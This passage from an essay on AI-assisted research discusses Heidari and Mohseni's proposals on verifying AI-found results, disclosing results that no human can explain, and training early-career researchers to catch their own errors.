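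Heidari and Mohseni also hold that researchers can verify only methods they understand, so a researcher who cannot program cannot faithfully check a simulation. The Riemann case suggests a narrower rule, that people must understand the check but not necessarily the method. The people who certified the proof understood how a kernel works and what the formal statement means, but not the argument. A simulation has no kernel, so the checker has to find the errors in the method itself, and understanding the check is much closer to understanding the method.

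One objection is that people can benefit from results they do not understand. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni accept such uses, but they ask researchers to state whether any human can explain an AI-found result and to disclose when an argument relies on an unexplained one. Researchers would then work first on explaining the results whose failure would do the most harm. These are proposals, not findings, and understanding comes in degrees, so one label would cover very different cases. But colleagues can fairly easily expose a false claim to understand a result by asking the author to explain it without AI.

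They care about understanding partly because people who know why a result holds can predict where it might fail, and so know what to test next. For the same reason, they recommend that early-career researchers find and fix their own errors until they can do so competently, and only then hand the job to AI.
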